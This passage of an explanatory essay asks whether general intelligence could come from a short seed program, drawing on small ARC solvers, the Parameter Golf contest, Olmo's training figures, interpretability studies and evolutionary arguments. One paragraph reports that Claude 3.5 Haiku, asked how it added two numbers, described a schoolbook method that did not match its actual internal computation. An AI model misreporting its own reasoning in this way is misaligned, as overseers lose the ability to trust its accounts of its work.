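Two other systems from 2025 drew attention because they did well on the same puzzles with far fewer weights than a language model. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient, has 27 million weights and reportedly solved 41 percent of ARC-AGI-1. Its design, inspired by the brain, has a "slow" module for planning and a "fast" one for details. A few months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network. TRM has 7 million weights and solved 45 percent.

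*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports later tests in which the brain-like design contributed little to HRM's success. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32 percent, and then changed one part at a time. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of the original. Feeding the answer back into the network to be improved mattered much more. A single round of this during training added 13 points, and eight passes scored twice as high as one.

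HRM normally trains on the examples from 960 puzzles, including the puzzles it will be tested on, though it never sees the answers it has to produce. In the most revealing experiment, ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the test puzzles, and its score fell only from 41 to 31 percent. HRM evidently learned most of what it needed from those examples and relatively little from the other puzzles.

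HRM and TRM also don't look at a puzzle's examples when they answer it. They get the new grid and an identification number, which they use to look up 512 learned values in a table. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, gave a trained TRM the wrong identification numbers, and its score fell from 40 percent to zero. They suggest that the table may store something like a program for each puzzle, which the small network then runs. In their tests, a vote among the answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle accounted for nearly 11 of the 40 points, and the first round of refinement produced almost all of the final accuracy.

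The published sizes leave this table out. According to *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), TRM's official version has 6.8 million weights in its network and another 448.7 million numbers in its table. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) explains that the table is so large because it has a separate row for every rotated, reflected or recoloured copy of every puzzle. The "7-million-parameter" model therefore has about 456 million learned numbers, more than 98 percent of them in the table.

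This makes the finished system much longer than it is reputed to be, but the seed program is still short. Every number in the finished system comes from the training code, some random choices and 3,988 pairs of grids. Even if every grid were the largest size, the pairs would take up only about three million bytes, while the finished TRM takes up 1.8 billion at four bytes per number. By the inequality for seed programs, almost all of those bytes result from computation or pseudorandom choices, so the number of weights is a poor guide to the length of the shortest description of these systems.

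TRM doesn't need the table for Sudoku or mazes, where the rules never change. *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* (2026) reports that one version with about five million weights solved 74.6 percent of difficult Sudoku puzzles at full precision and 74.5 percent with carefully chosen four-bit weights. The four-bit weights take up about 2.5 million bytes. A conventional program of less than a kilobyte can solve any ordinary Sudoku by trying digits and backtracking. Even a heavily compressed network can therefore be thousands of times longer than the shortest program for its task.

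### Where the puzzle scores stand

Small solvers have continued to improve. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared different designs under the same conditions and again found no general benefit from separate slow and fast modules. Its best model solves 59.5 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 98 percent of the Sudoku puzzles. The model has 13.6 million weights, probably not counting a table like TRM's, since it uses the same training procedure.

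But large language models now score far higher. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 scored above 90 percent on both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The scores below come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences don't mean much. The human figures come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and CompressARC's ARC-AGI-2 score comes from ARC Prize.

| Solver | Weights, without tables | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
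|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | about 4% |
| HRM, hidden puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 13.6 million | 59.5% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | not published | over 90% | over 90% |
| People | – | 97% and 98% (two testers) | at least two testers solved each puzzle |

The small solvers lose most of their ability on the harder puzzles, while GPT-5.6 does about equally well on both sets. This suggests the small solvers learned a limited range of rules rather than a general way of finding rules. The comparison doesn't show that a general method has to be long, because GPT-5.6 also had far more data and computation.

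The newest version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent when it could use OpenAI's system for keeping track of its earlier reasoning, and 62.7 percent in the standard set-up. The model usually needed fewer actions than a typical person. HRM and TRM in their original form couldn't start on a new game, because they would have no identification number for it.

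### The best language model in 16 megabytes

In March 2026 OpenAI launched Parameter Golf, a contest to build the best language model whose compressed weights and training code fit into 16 million bytes. That is about as much data as the text of 27 books, or a quarter of the DNA under selection in the human genome. Training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 chips, which is around 5 × 10¹⁸ operations at the chips' top speed.

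The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen web text. OpenAI's starting model needed 1.2244. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) report that the best verified score within the deadline was 1.058, which is 13.6 percent lower. No single idea accounted for most of the improvement. Storing each weight in six bits worked better than using eight because it left room for a larger network, but using one bit lost too much accuracy. Some of the improvement came from the scoring procedure, because giving the model more of the preceding text for each prediction lowered the score by 0.032 without changing the model.

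Only one technique clearly stood out among the entries that were already competitive. It combined the network with a table of which characters or words tend to follow which, a method much older than neural language models. Entries that used it scored about 0.08 bits better on average. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and these entries may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a small language model works best as a combination of methods.

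Some of the successful models also learned during the test. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes an entry that predicted a passage, received its score, and then adjusted its weights to that passage before predicting the next one. Such a model can use information that was never in its 16 million bytes. The contest therefore rewarded models for fitting a little ability to learn, as well as skill, into the size limit, although the learning only had to help predict more of the same document.

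A single score for text prediction can't show whether a small model has lost facts, reasoning or both. Facts are likely to go first because a person's date of birth doesn't follow from anything else, so each extra date takes up extra space, while a rule of arithmetic or grammar takes up the same space however often the model uses it. Sixteen million bytes could hold at most about eight million dates at 16 bits each, even if they held nothing else.

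In practice, reasoning seems to suffer as well. A blog post about the contest, also called *Parameter Golf*, opens with what appears to be a sample from one of the models, a recipe that calls for "an infinite wooden cake". The grammar is mostly fine, but the text makes no sense. Paudel and Sheshappanavar mention an earlier experiment, TinyStories, in which very small models wrote coherent English after training on simple children's stories. These examples suggest that a small model can be fluent and fairly sensible about a narrow subject, but has trouble with the variety of the web. They don't show how much of that trouble comes from missing knowledge. And because training was limited to ten minutes, a better 16-megabyte model almost certainly exists.

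These experiments provide strong evidence that narrow skills can have short descriptions but only weak evidence about general learners, mainly because the networks weren't general learners before they were shrunk. A direct test would shrink a system that learns well in many domains and measure how quickly the smaller version learns skills that neither version has practised.

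## What is short and what is long in a large language model

A large language model starts as a network of random weights. The training code gives it passages of text and adjusts the weights so that the network predicts each next token slightly better. The code is short, and the best of these networks can do a wider range of tasks than any other artificial system. This does not by itself prove that a short program can produce general intelligence, because the result also depends on an enormous amount of text, and the trained network is itself very long.

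### The code, the text and the weights

Companies rarely publish the text they train on, so an exact accounting needs a model whose developers have released everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The larger version has 32 billion weights. It is well behind the leading commercial models, but an updated Olmo scored 78 percent on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics contest for secondary-school students. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model that is just as open.

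At two bytes each, Olmo's weights take up 64 billion bytes. The main stage of training used 5.5 trillion tokens of text, and later stages added a few percent more. The developers' collection of web pages has about 4.5 bytes per token, which would make the training text about 25 trillion bytes long. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) gives similar ratios for a range of models, with medians of 4.17 bytes per token for English encyclopedia articles and 4.60 for news. Computer code has fewer bytes per token.

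The raw size overstates the information in the text, because text can be compressed. At 1.058 bits per byte, the rate of the best small model in the Parameter Golf contest, the text would shrink to about 3.3 trillion bytes. Removing repeated documents would shrink it further.

*microgpt*, by Andrej Karpathy (2026), a founding member of OpenAI, is probably the shortest complete program for training a language model. Its 200 lines of Python contain every step of training and running a small model and need no additional libraries. "Everything else is just efficiency," Karpathy writes. The network has only about 4,000 weights and generates plausible new names. The code would be far too slow to train a large model.

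Karpathy's nanochat, a more practical program, has around 8,000 lines and includes everything needed for a small imitation of ChatGPT, even the web page (Willison, *nanochat*, 2025). Training for four hours on eight H100 chips costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a simple conversation. The code is about 334 kilobytes, according to *Build a ChatGPT Clone for $100* (2025). This figure excludes PyTorch, the large software library that nanochat relies on, but microgpt shows that the essential parts of such a library are short.

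| Part | Bytes | 300-page books |
|---|---|---|
| microgpt | about 8,000 | 4 pages |
| nanochat | 334,000 | half a book |
| Olmo's weights | 64 billion | 107,000 |
| Olmo's training text, compressed | about 3.3 trillion | 5.5 million |
| Olmo's training text | about 25 trillion | 41 million |

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so Olmo needed roughly 10²⁴ operations. A computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second could do this in 12 days. The actual project took about 56 days on up to 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost about $2.75 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour.

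### How much of the network comes from the code

The inequality for seed programs applies to the weights as well:

K(weights) ≤ length of code + length of text + length of random seed + a constant.

The right-hand side is tiny for AlphaZero, which learned without outside data. For Olmo it is too large to be a useful limit, because the training text is hundreds of times longer than the weights. A program that contained the weights and printed them would be much shorter than one that contained the text.

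The inequality is more informative if the text comes free. Let K(weights | text) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the weights when it can read the training text. Then

K(weights | text) ≤ length of code + length of random seed + a constant.

If the code is about as long as nanochat, it would fill half a book, while the network it produces from the text would fill 107,000 books. The random seed adds only a few bytes. The code and seed can therefore account for only a tiny share of the information in the weights. The rest must come from the text, except for what looks like information but is really the result of computation.

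The true figure for Olmo is somewhat higher. Its code is longer, partly because it has to coordinate a thousand chips. The developers also sorted the web pages into 480 groups by topic and quality, and repeated the best pages up to seven times, but recording a ten-bit ratio for each group would take only 600 bytes. An exact copy of the weights might also require a record of rounding errors, since chips can add the same numbers in different orders. Like many of evolution's frozen accidents, these errors hardly matter, because a run with different ones would almost certainly have produced an equally capable network.

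Olmo's weights have room for less than a tenth of a bit per token of training text, so the model can't have memorised most of that text. It has to rely on patterns that recur and facts that appear often.

People took a very long time to produce those patterns and facts. Web pages make up 76 percent of the main training text, academic documents 14 percent and computer code 7 percent, and much of this text records discoveries that took centuries. In Bennett's terms, the text is already logically deep, so a short program can quickly produce something deep from it. Suppose the text draws on twenty years of thinking by each of a billion people. At the earlier estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations per person, that thinking took 2 × 10³⁴ operations, twenty billion times as many as Olmo's training.

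Olmo is therefore strong evidence that a short program can produce a broadly capable network from a civilisation's writings, but it provides no evidence that the same program could produce one without them.

### Is the learner intelligent, or only the trained network?

One interpretation of these figures is that the short learner is the intelligence and the weights are its knowledge. A doctor's brain contains far more medical information than a baby's, but we don't count medical textbooks as part of the human design. Much the same training method works on English, Chinese, computer code and protein sequences, as we would expect of a general learner.

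The alternative is that only the trained network is intelligent, and that the short code just postpones the complexity until training. Before training, the network outputs gibberish. During training it improves slowly and needs many examples. Afterwards it can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The code doesn't describe this ability, which is called in-context learning and is the part of a language model that most resembles quick human learning.

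The working definition of general intelligence favours the trained network, but it applies only to the finished system, so it isn't an objection to a short seed program. (The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes would reject both interpretations, since he thinks language models lack the core of intelligence.)

The disagreement is about what the weights contain. They might hold one compact method and a huge number of facts. In that case it would be roughly right to call the intelligence short and the knowledge long, even though the method came from training. If they hold thousands of separate skills, the network is an ensemble intelligence and couldn't be much shorter without losing abilities. Legg's theorem doesn't settle this, because it requires a long predictor only for sequences that are impractically slow to compute.

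### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods able to use more computation had overtaken those systems. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, so researchers should program only the methods that let a system discover them. He was therefore recommending a short seed program, which he expected to produce a long finished system.

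In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) calls the essay "a bit of biblical text" among people who work on the most advanced language models. They assume these models confirm its argument, because performance rises predictably with computation.

Sutton himself disagrees. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he calls language models a dead end. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, thinks the best version of the argument is that language models can't learn on the job, so they will eventually need a new architecture that can, and it wouldn't need a separate training phase. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel accepts several of the criticisms, including the one about language models' reliance on human data, but argues that learning by imitation complements reinforcement learning.

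Karpathy partly agrees with Sutton too. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly 'bitter lesson' compliant* (2025), he grants that language models aren't a single clean algorithm, because people add their own judgement when they select data, write examples and design rewards. But he doesn't think animals are clean learners either, since they are born with billions of parameters trained by evolution. Like Zador, Karpathy sees evolution as an outer loop of learning, Zvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*.

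Because of the genomic bottleneck, short rules must generate most of those parameters. Still, the human DNA under selection is nearly 200 times as long as nanochat. Karpathy's objection is a good reply to anyone who cites animals as proof that a learner can start with almost nothing.

The claim that large language models are a dead end is hard to reconcile with recent results. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep track of its earlier reasoning, which is a kind of learning on the job. Sutton's point about human data is stronger, because it concerns how much the short learning program can do by itself.

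### Where the improvements came from

If the learner matters most, better learning algorithms should explain much of the recent progress. One estimate is that algorithmic improvements between 2012 and 2023 reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They removed recent innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the innovations had reduced the computation by less than a factor of two. The complete modern design was only about eight times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before transformers.

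But the advantage of transformers grew with scale. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 to the "Chinchilla" rule of increasing the number of weights and the amount of text at the same rate, and 2.6 to the other changes. The product of these factors is about 3,360, and the first two account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights.

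Both big changes take little code. A basic transformer is only part of microgpt's 200 lines, and the Chinchilla rule fits in a sentence. If the estimate is roughly right, the learner became thousands of times more efficient while staying short. But much of that gain is available only to developers with a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that even a sudden leap in algorithms might not bring arbitrarily large advances until there is enough computing power to exploit it.

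In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Among the best models, computation explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The top model's training computation rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, while the algorithmic progress that all developers shared was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation. Techniques mattered more for small models. Major developers cut the computation needed for a fairly low score by a factor of 50.

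Mertens and colleagues calculate computation as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so more computation means a longer network, a longer text, or both. Their result suggests that the best models improved mainly because these long parts got longer. This is evidence against attributing all of a model's intelligence to the short program that trains it.

The quality of the text matters as well as the amount. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and a co-author combined seven training recipes with seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Newer text helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

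The experiment used at most a hundred-thousandth of Olmo's training computation, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and the co-author suspect that careful selection matters less for large networks, which have room for more. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly for making very large training runs possible, a benefit their measure can't capture.

Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, cite a comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another. Their experiments measure how well a network predicts text, whereas Patel measures correct answers. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) explains why this difference matters. Qwen3, a recent model, was trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and quiz questions. Llama 2, from 2023, was trained mostly on random web pages and is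 probably better at predicting obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most progress in software might come from better data and a few changes that help at large scale.

Better text doesn't have to be longer, though. Most of Patel's collections were different selections from the same archive of web pages, and a rule for selecting pages can be far shorter than the pages. So these gains are compatible with a short seed program that has the archive to select from.

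*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) gives more direct evidence for a general learner. It optimises the network's architecture separately for each of several tasks. An architecture optimised for one collection of language or code worked almost as well on the others, and none was much better than a standard transformer. Specialised architectures helped much more on exact algorithmic tasks. One short design seems to be enough for a wide range of text, but may be poorly suited to some kinds of precise calculation.

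### Practice material for particular skills

Developers increasingly train models on material made to teach particular skills. After the main stage, Olmo trained on a mix of 100 billion tokens, at least 48 billion of them synthetic. The mix included mathematics problems, Python programs, question-and-answer pairs and worked examples of reasoning. Later stages used example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could often check. Companies also build simulated workplaces where models can practise tasks such as fixing software.

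In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) argues that models may not have become much better at learning from a given amount of data in recent years, and that developers have instead given them broader and better data. He compares the models' abilities to a galaxy and the data to the invisible black hole that holds it together. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), he emphasises the huge quantity of high-quality material for specific tasks.

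A model's need for separate practice on every skill suggests an ensemble intelligence, but the amount of practice is better evidence, because a general learner would need some practice too, and skills learned from one kind of material may carry over to others. In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, oneill c mentions a thousand attempts per task to learn one skill. People usually need far fewer, which suggests that the training method is a weak learner even if it is a general one.

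### Neat algorithms and collections of local rules

Researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks have found both neat algorithms and untidy collections of rules.

The clearest example of a neat algorithm comes from a tiny transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues examined in 2023. It had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. At first it memorised its training examples. After much more training, it represented each number as an angle, combined the angles with trigonometric formulas, and read off the answer. This method works for every pair of numbers and can be described very briefly.

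Real language models contain some neat parts too. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. The rule takes one line to state and works even on sequences of random tokens. Induction heads appear quite suddenly during training, at about the time in-context learning improves sharply.

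Arithmetic in large models is less tidy. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models added and multiplied using a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as an answer within a certain range, and many of these weak signals combined to produce the correct answer. Anthropic found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. To add 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the one.

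*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examines behaviour instead of neurons. Earlier work had found that language models' predictions depend heavily on superficial properties, such as how common a word is, which words usually appear together, and how similar a word's meaning is to its context. The study tests how well these properties explain the predictions of 1,314 network snapshots, taken from three architectures with six training runs each and 73 snapshots per run. Behaviour went through consistent phases across architectures, training data and scales, so the course of learning seems to depend little on any of these. But superficial cues predict ordinary text fairly well, so the study can't show how a model solves a hard problem.

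The neatest algorithms come from small networks trained for a long time on one exact task. Large models have to divide their weights among many tasks, and a rough rule that is usually right may need fewer weights than an exact one. The findings moderately favour the view that the trained network contains an ensemble, with a few short and very general parts that many tasks share.

A network with messy internal parts can still carry out a systematic method if it writes down its intermediate steps. A person who adds long numbers on paper also relies on memorised sums of single digits, and the written procedure lets them add numbers of any length. Current models often reason in writing before they answer, so a study of single predictions may miss much of their generality.

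Much of the network's length may be factual knowledge. In experiments from 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that networks can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. If that holds for Olmo, it has room for about 8 billion bytes of facts, enough to fill about 13,000 books. Nobody has managed to remove the facts cleanly and measure the length of what remains.

### What a person learns from

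A person also combines a seed program with data, so we can compare a person with a language model. Someone who hears and reads ten million words a year has encountered 200 million by the age of twenty. At six bytes a word, including the space, that is 1.2 billion bytes.

| | Person at twenty | Olmo |
|---|---|---|
| Seed program | 62 million bytes of DNA under selection | about 334,000 bytes, if as short as nanochat |
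| Language | about 1.2 billion bytes | about 25 trillion bytes |
| Input from one eye | about 500 trillion bytes | none |
| Computation | about 2 × 10²⁵ operations | about 10²⁴ operations |

Olmo was trained on about 20,000 times as much language as a person receives. The gap is larger for leading models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* mentions hundreds of trillions of tokens, and 200 trillion would be about 750,000 times what a person receives, close to the million-fold gap in the title of oneill c's post.

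If we count the senses, the comparison reverses, because one eye sends the brain about twenty times as many bytes as Olmo's entire training text contains. But most of those bytes can't be necessary for general intelligence, because people who are blind from birth never receive them and are just as intelligent. They do have touch and hearing, and they can act on the world and learn what happens. Olmo had none of these during its main stage of training.

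The computation figures are surprisingly close, given how uncertain the brain estimate is. By these figures, Olmo needed far more language than a person but less computation, so needing more data doesn't mean that language models need more computation overall.

oneill c accepts that the million-fold gap is real but says it measures "the wrong loop". On one version of this argument, the main stage of training is comparable to evolution, and we should compare a person's learning with what the trained network does in a new situation. The network then looks much more efficient, since it can often learn from a handful of examples. But this changes the seed in the comparison as well. The starting point is no longer half a book of code but 64 billion bytes of weights, about a thousand times as much as the DNA under selection.

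If we count the code as the seed, a person's program is nearly 200 times as long as the language model's, and a person needs a small fraction of the text. The extra length may contain inborn structure that helps people learn so quickly. Their senses and their ability to experiment could also explain much of the difference. Nobody has separated these explanations by training a language model with a child's amount of language and a child's opportunities to act. If inborn structure is the main reason, a program that learns as quickly as a child may have to be closer in length to the genome than to nanochat.

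## How hard a short program for general intelligence would be to find

Someone would still have to find the program, whether it is as short as nanochat or as long as the genome. In a blind search, every extra bit of length doubles the work. But people don't search blindly, and how hard a program is for them to write depends much less on its length. They can write a word processor that takes up hundreds of millions of bytes, but they couldn't have designed a bacterium, whose genome takes up about one million.

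### A bacterium in 1.25 million bytes

The genome of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, has about five million letters. At two bits each, they take up 1.25 million bytes, or about two 300-page books. With these instructions a cell can swim towards food, repair its DNA and copy itself in twenty minutes. In *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, Malmesbury argues that people can't make a working butterfly because butterflies are too simple, not too complex. Simple here means simpler than a machine people would design to do the same job. Even a robot butterfly that couldn't lay eggs would probably need a much longer description than the insect.

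Engineers usually divide a machine into parts with one job each, so that people can understand and test the parts separately. This makes the design longer. Evolution doesn't require anyone to understand the design, so it can keep a protein that does several jobs at once, even if nobody could have planned it.

The claim is too strong as a general rule. Readers replied with examples of simple human inventions, such as the wax motor that locks a washing machine, and Malmesbury admitted underestimating people. Others pointed out that Microsoft Word is long mainly because its programmers save their own time instead of disk space. Programmers can make software much smaller when they try. The shooting game *.kkrieger* fits into less than 100 kilobytes, and one reader guessed that a version built with a modern game engine would need at least a gigabyte.

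Better evidence comes from an experiment that Clyde Hutchison, Craig Venter and colleagues published in 2016. They wanted to make the smallest genome that could keep a cell alive and growing in the lab. Their first designs, based on what biologists knew about genes, didn't produce a living cell. They succeeded by disrupting an existing bacterium's genes to see which ones it could do without. The resulting genome had 473 genes and about 531,000 letters, which would fill 66 pages, and the researchers didn't know what 149 of the genes did. They didn't know enough biology to write a short genome from scratch, so they had to shorten a working one by trial and error.

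Blind trial and error wouldn't have worked either. A commenter on Malmesbury's post gives the example of *Minecraft*, a game that generates each world from a seed number. If a useful arrangement of blocks takes 100 bits to specify, it will appear at a given place in only about one world in 2¹⁰⁰, however elaborate the generator is. By the same reasoning, 10⁴⁴ organisms with random genomes would find only about 146 bits of useful design. *E. coli* almost certainly contains far more than that, and evolution could find it only because partial successes guided later attempts.

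### What evolution's success shows

There is an old argument that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too, at worst by repeating the search on a computer. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They estimated that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any one time, most of them in insects. A simple model of a neuron takes about a thousand operations a second, and a billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so simulating all these neurons for that long would take

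10²⁵ × 10³ × 3 × 10¹⁶ = 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations.

With simpler or more detailed neurons, their range runs from about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹.

| Process | Operations | Time at 10¹⁸ operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Training Olmo | 10²⁴ | 12 days |
| Twenty years of one human brain | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 months |
| Evolution of nervous systems, lowest estimate | 3 × 10³⁸ | 700 times the age of the universe |
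| The same, simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 700 million times the age of the universe |

These figures leave out the animals' bodies and surroundings, which could take more computation to simulate than their neurons. But most of evolution had nothing to do with intelligence, so a programmer who selected only for intelligence could skip a great deal of it, though nobody knows how much.

A more serious problem with the argument is that our own existence may be very weak evidence of how difficult the search was. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in 10³⁰. In a large enough universe it still evolves somewhere, and everyone who wonders about the question lives on one of those planets. They would see the same thing if it evolved on one planet in a thousand. At odds of one in 10³⁰, anyone who copied evolution would expect to run the whole search 10³⁰ times, which would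 take about 3 × 10⁷⁴ operations.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. According to the self-indication assumption, a theory becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. This would favour the one-in-a-thousand theory by a factor of 10²⁷, and the argument from evolution would be nearly as strong as it first seemed. According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. Under this assumption, both theories predict our observations equally well, provided the universe is large enough.

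Other animals provide evidence that doesn't depend on this dispute. Octopuses solve problems and learn from experience, although their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. We would exist even if octopuses had never become clever, so any luck our own existence required can't explain their abilities. Shulman and Bostrom therefore take convergent evolution as evidence that much of the path from simple nervous systems to complex learning was not extremely improbable. It is weaker evidence about the last step, since only one species has developed science.

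The timing of evolution on Earth can suggest how many unlikely steps led to intelligence, but not how unlikely each one was. The physicist Brandon Carter showed in 1983 that if several very unlikely steps have to happen before a deadline, then on the few planets where they all do, they tend to be spread evenly over the available time. Earth has been habitable for about four billion years and may have about one billion left, which would be consistent with around four such steps. But the spacing is almost the same whether each step had a chance of one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

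### An easy module and a hard one

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares general intelligence to NP-complete problems. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving any of these problems, but a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be like such a method, because people could hand it any other problem. The post therefore conjectures that intelligent programs have high Levin complexity and that the time needed to find a good one grows exponentially with its length. If so, evolution can't have found the program for human intelligence by ordinary selection and must have been extraordinarily lucky.

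The obvious place for the lucky step is between our chimpanzee-like ancestors and us. But several such steps wouldn't all be expected in the last few million years, and human brains changed in many ways during that time. The post's solution is to divide intelligence into two modules:

1. An early version of an easy module, which natural selection can improve gradually, works together with a crude heuristic that is good enough for a narrow range of problems.
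2. By sheer luck, a hard module appears that does the heuristic's job far better. It contains most of the complexity.
3. Selection quickly adapts the easy module to its new partner.

The story would be less plausible if some other useful trait had evolved just before the lucky step, since that would be a strange coincidence. The post's best candidate is hands, which it dates to 100 million years ago. According to the post, this isn't recent enough to be a problem, given that Earth will have trees for another 600 million years.

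If the story is true, people can't create the hard module from scratch. They would have to copy it from the brain and could improve only the easy module.

The comments raise several good objections. A problem can be exponentially hard in general and still be manageable at the size that matters. A program that solves an NP-complete problem can be tiny, though slow. Chimpanzees already have some self-awareness and understanding of other minds, which suggests an earlier step. The author also added a note calling the post's treatment of observer selection "unforgivably oversimplified". The conjecture is unproven, and the division into two modules serves mainly to reconcile it with the timing.

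Large language models also suggest a way around the problem, one the post doesn't consider. They learn from text written by people, so they can pick up some of the hard module's abilities without anyone finding the module or examining a brain. Their success therefore undermines the practical conclusion, but it provides little evidence about how hard the search would be without human data.

### The dispute over a core insight

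In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into the architecture of a mind could make an enormous difference. He pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same structure, but only humans have gone to the Moon. He thought a small team with the right insights might build an AI that improved its own design and soon overtook everyone else.

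Hanson thought that most of a mind's power would come from a huge stock of knowledge and modest methods, which many people would have to accumulate over a long time. He defended Cyc, a project that had paid people since 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge as logical statements. When AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games in 2017, Yudkowsky took its simple design as evidence against this view. Hanson replied that Go was a narrow domain, and that a general system would need a great many such tools.

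Yudkowsky and Hanson were each partly right about language models. The short learning program behind these models has been far more successful than writing knowledge down by hand, which favours Yudkowsky. But the models depend on a civilisation's writings, and large companies developed the best ones over several years, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

In *Realism about rationality* (2018), Richard Ngo questioned the related assumption that intelligence has a simple and powerful theory, as momentum does in physics. He thought intelligence was more like fitness in biology. Fitness is easy to define, roughly as an organism's expected number of offspring, but no short theory explains what makes organisms fit, because that depends on many details of their bodies and surroundings.

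Ngo's view is compatible with a short seed program. Natural selection has simple rules, and it produces fit organisms without any theory of what makes them fit. His doubts about a theory of intelligence matter more for how hard the program would be to find. Researchers might derive the right program on paper if they had a theory like that of momentum, but otherwise they have to experiment.

### Byrnes's case for a simple core

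Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that language models lack an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. His standard for AGI is a system that could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He regards the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, and notes that the design of the whole brain has to fit into the genome. People with brains of this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, although our ancestors on the savannah needed none of them. The same brain can learn to control a new kind of robot remotely with a few hours of practice. Byrnes expects a single AI design to be just as flexible. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about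 how the cortex works, but none has led to a program that can do what the cortex does. He concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

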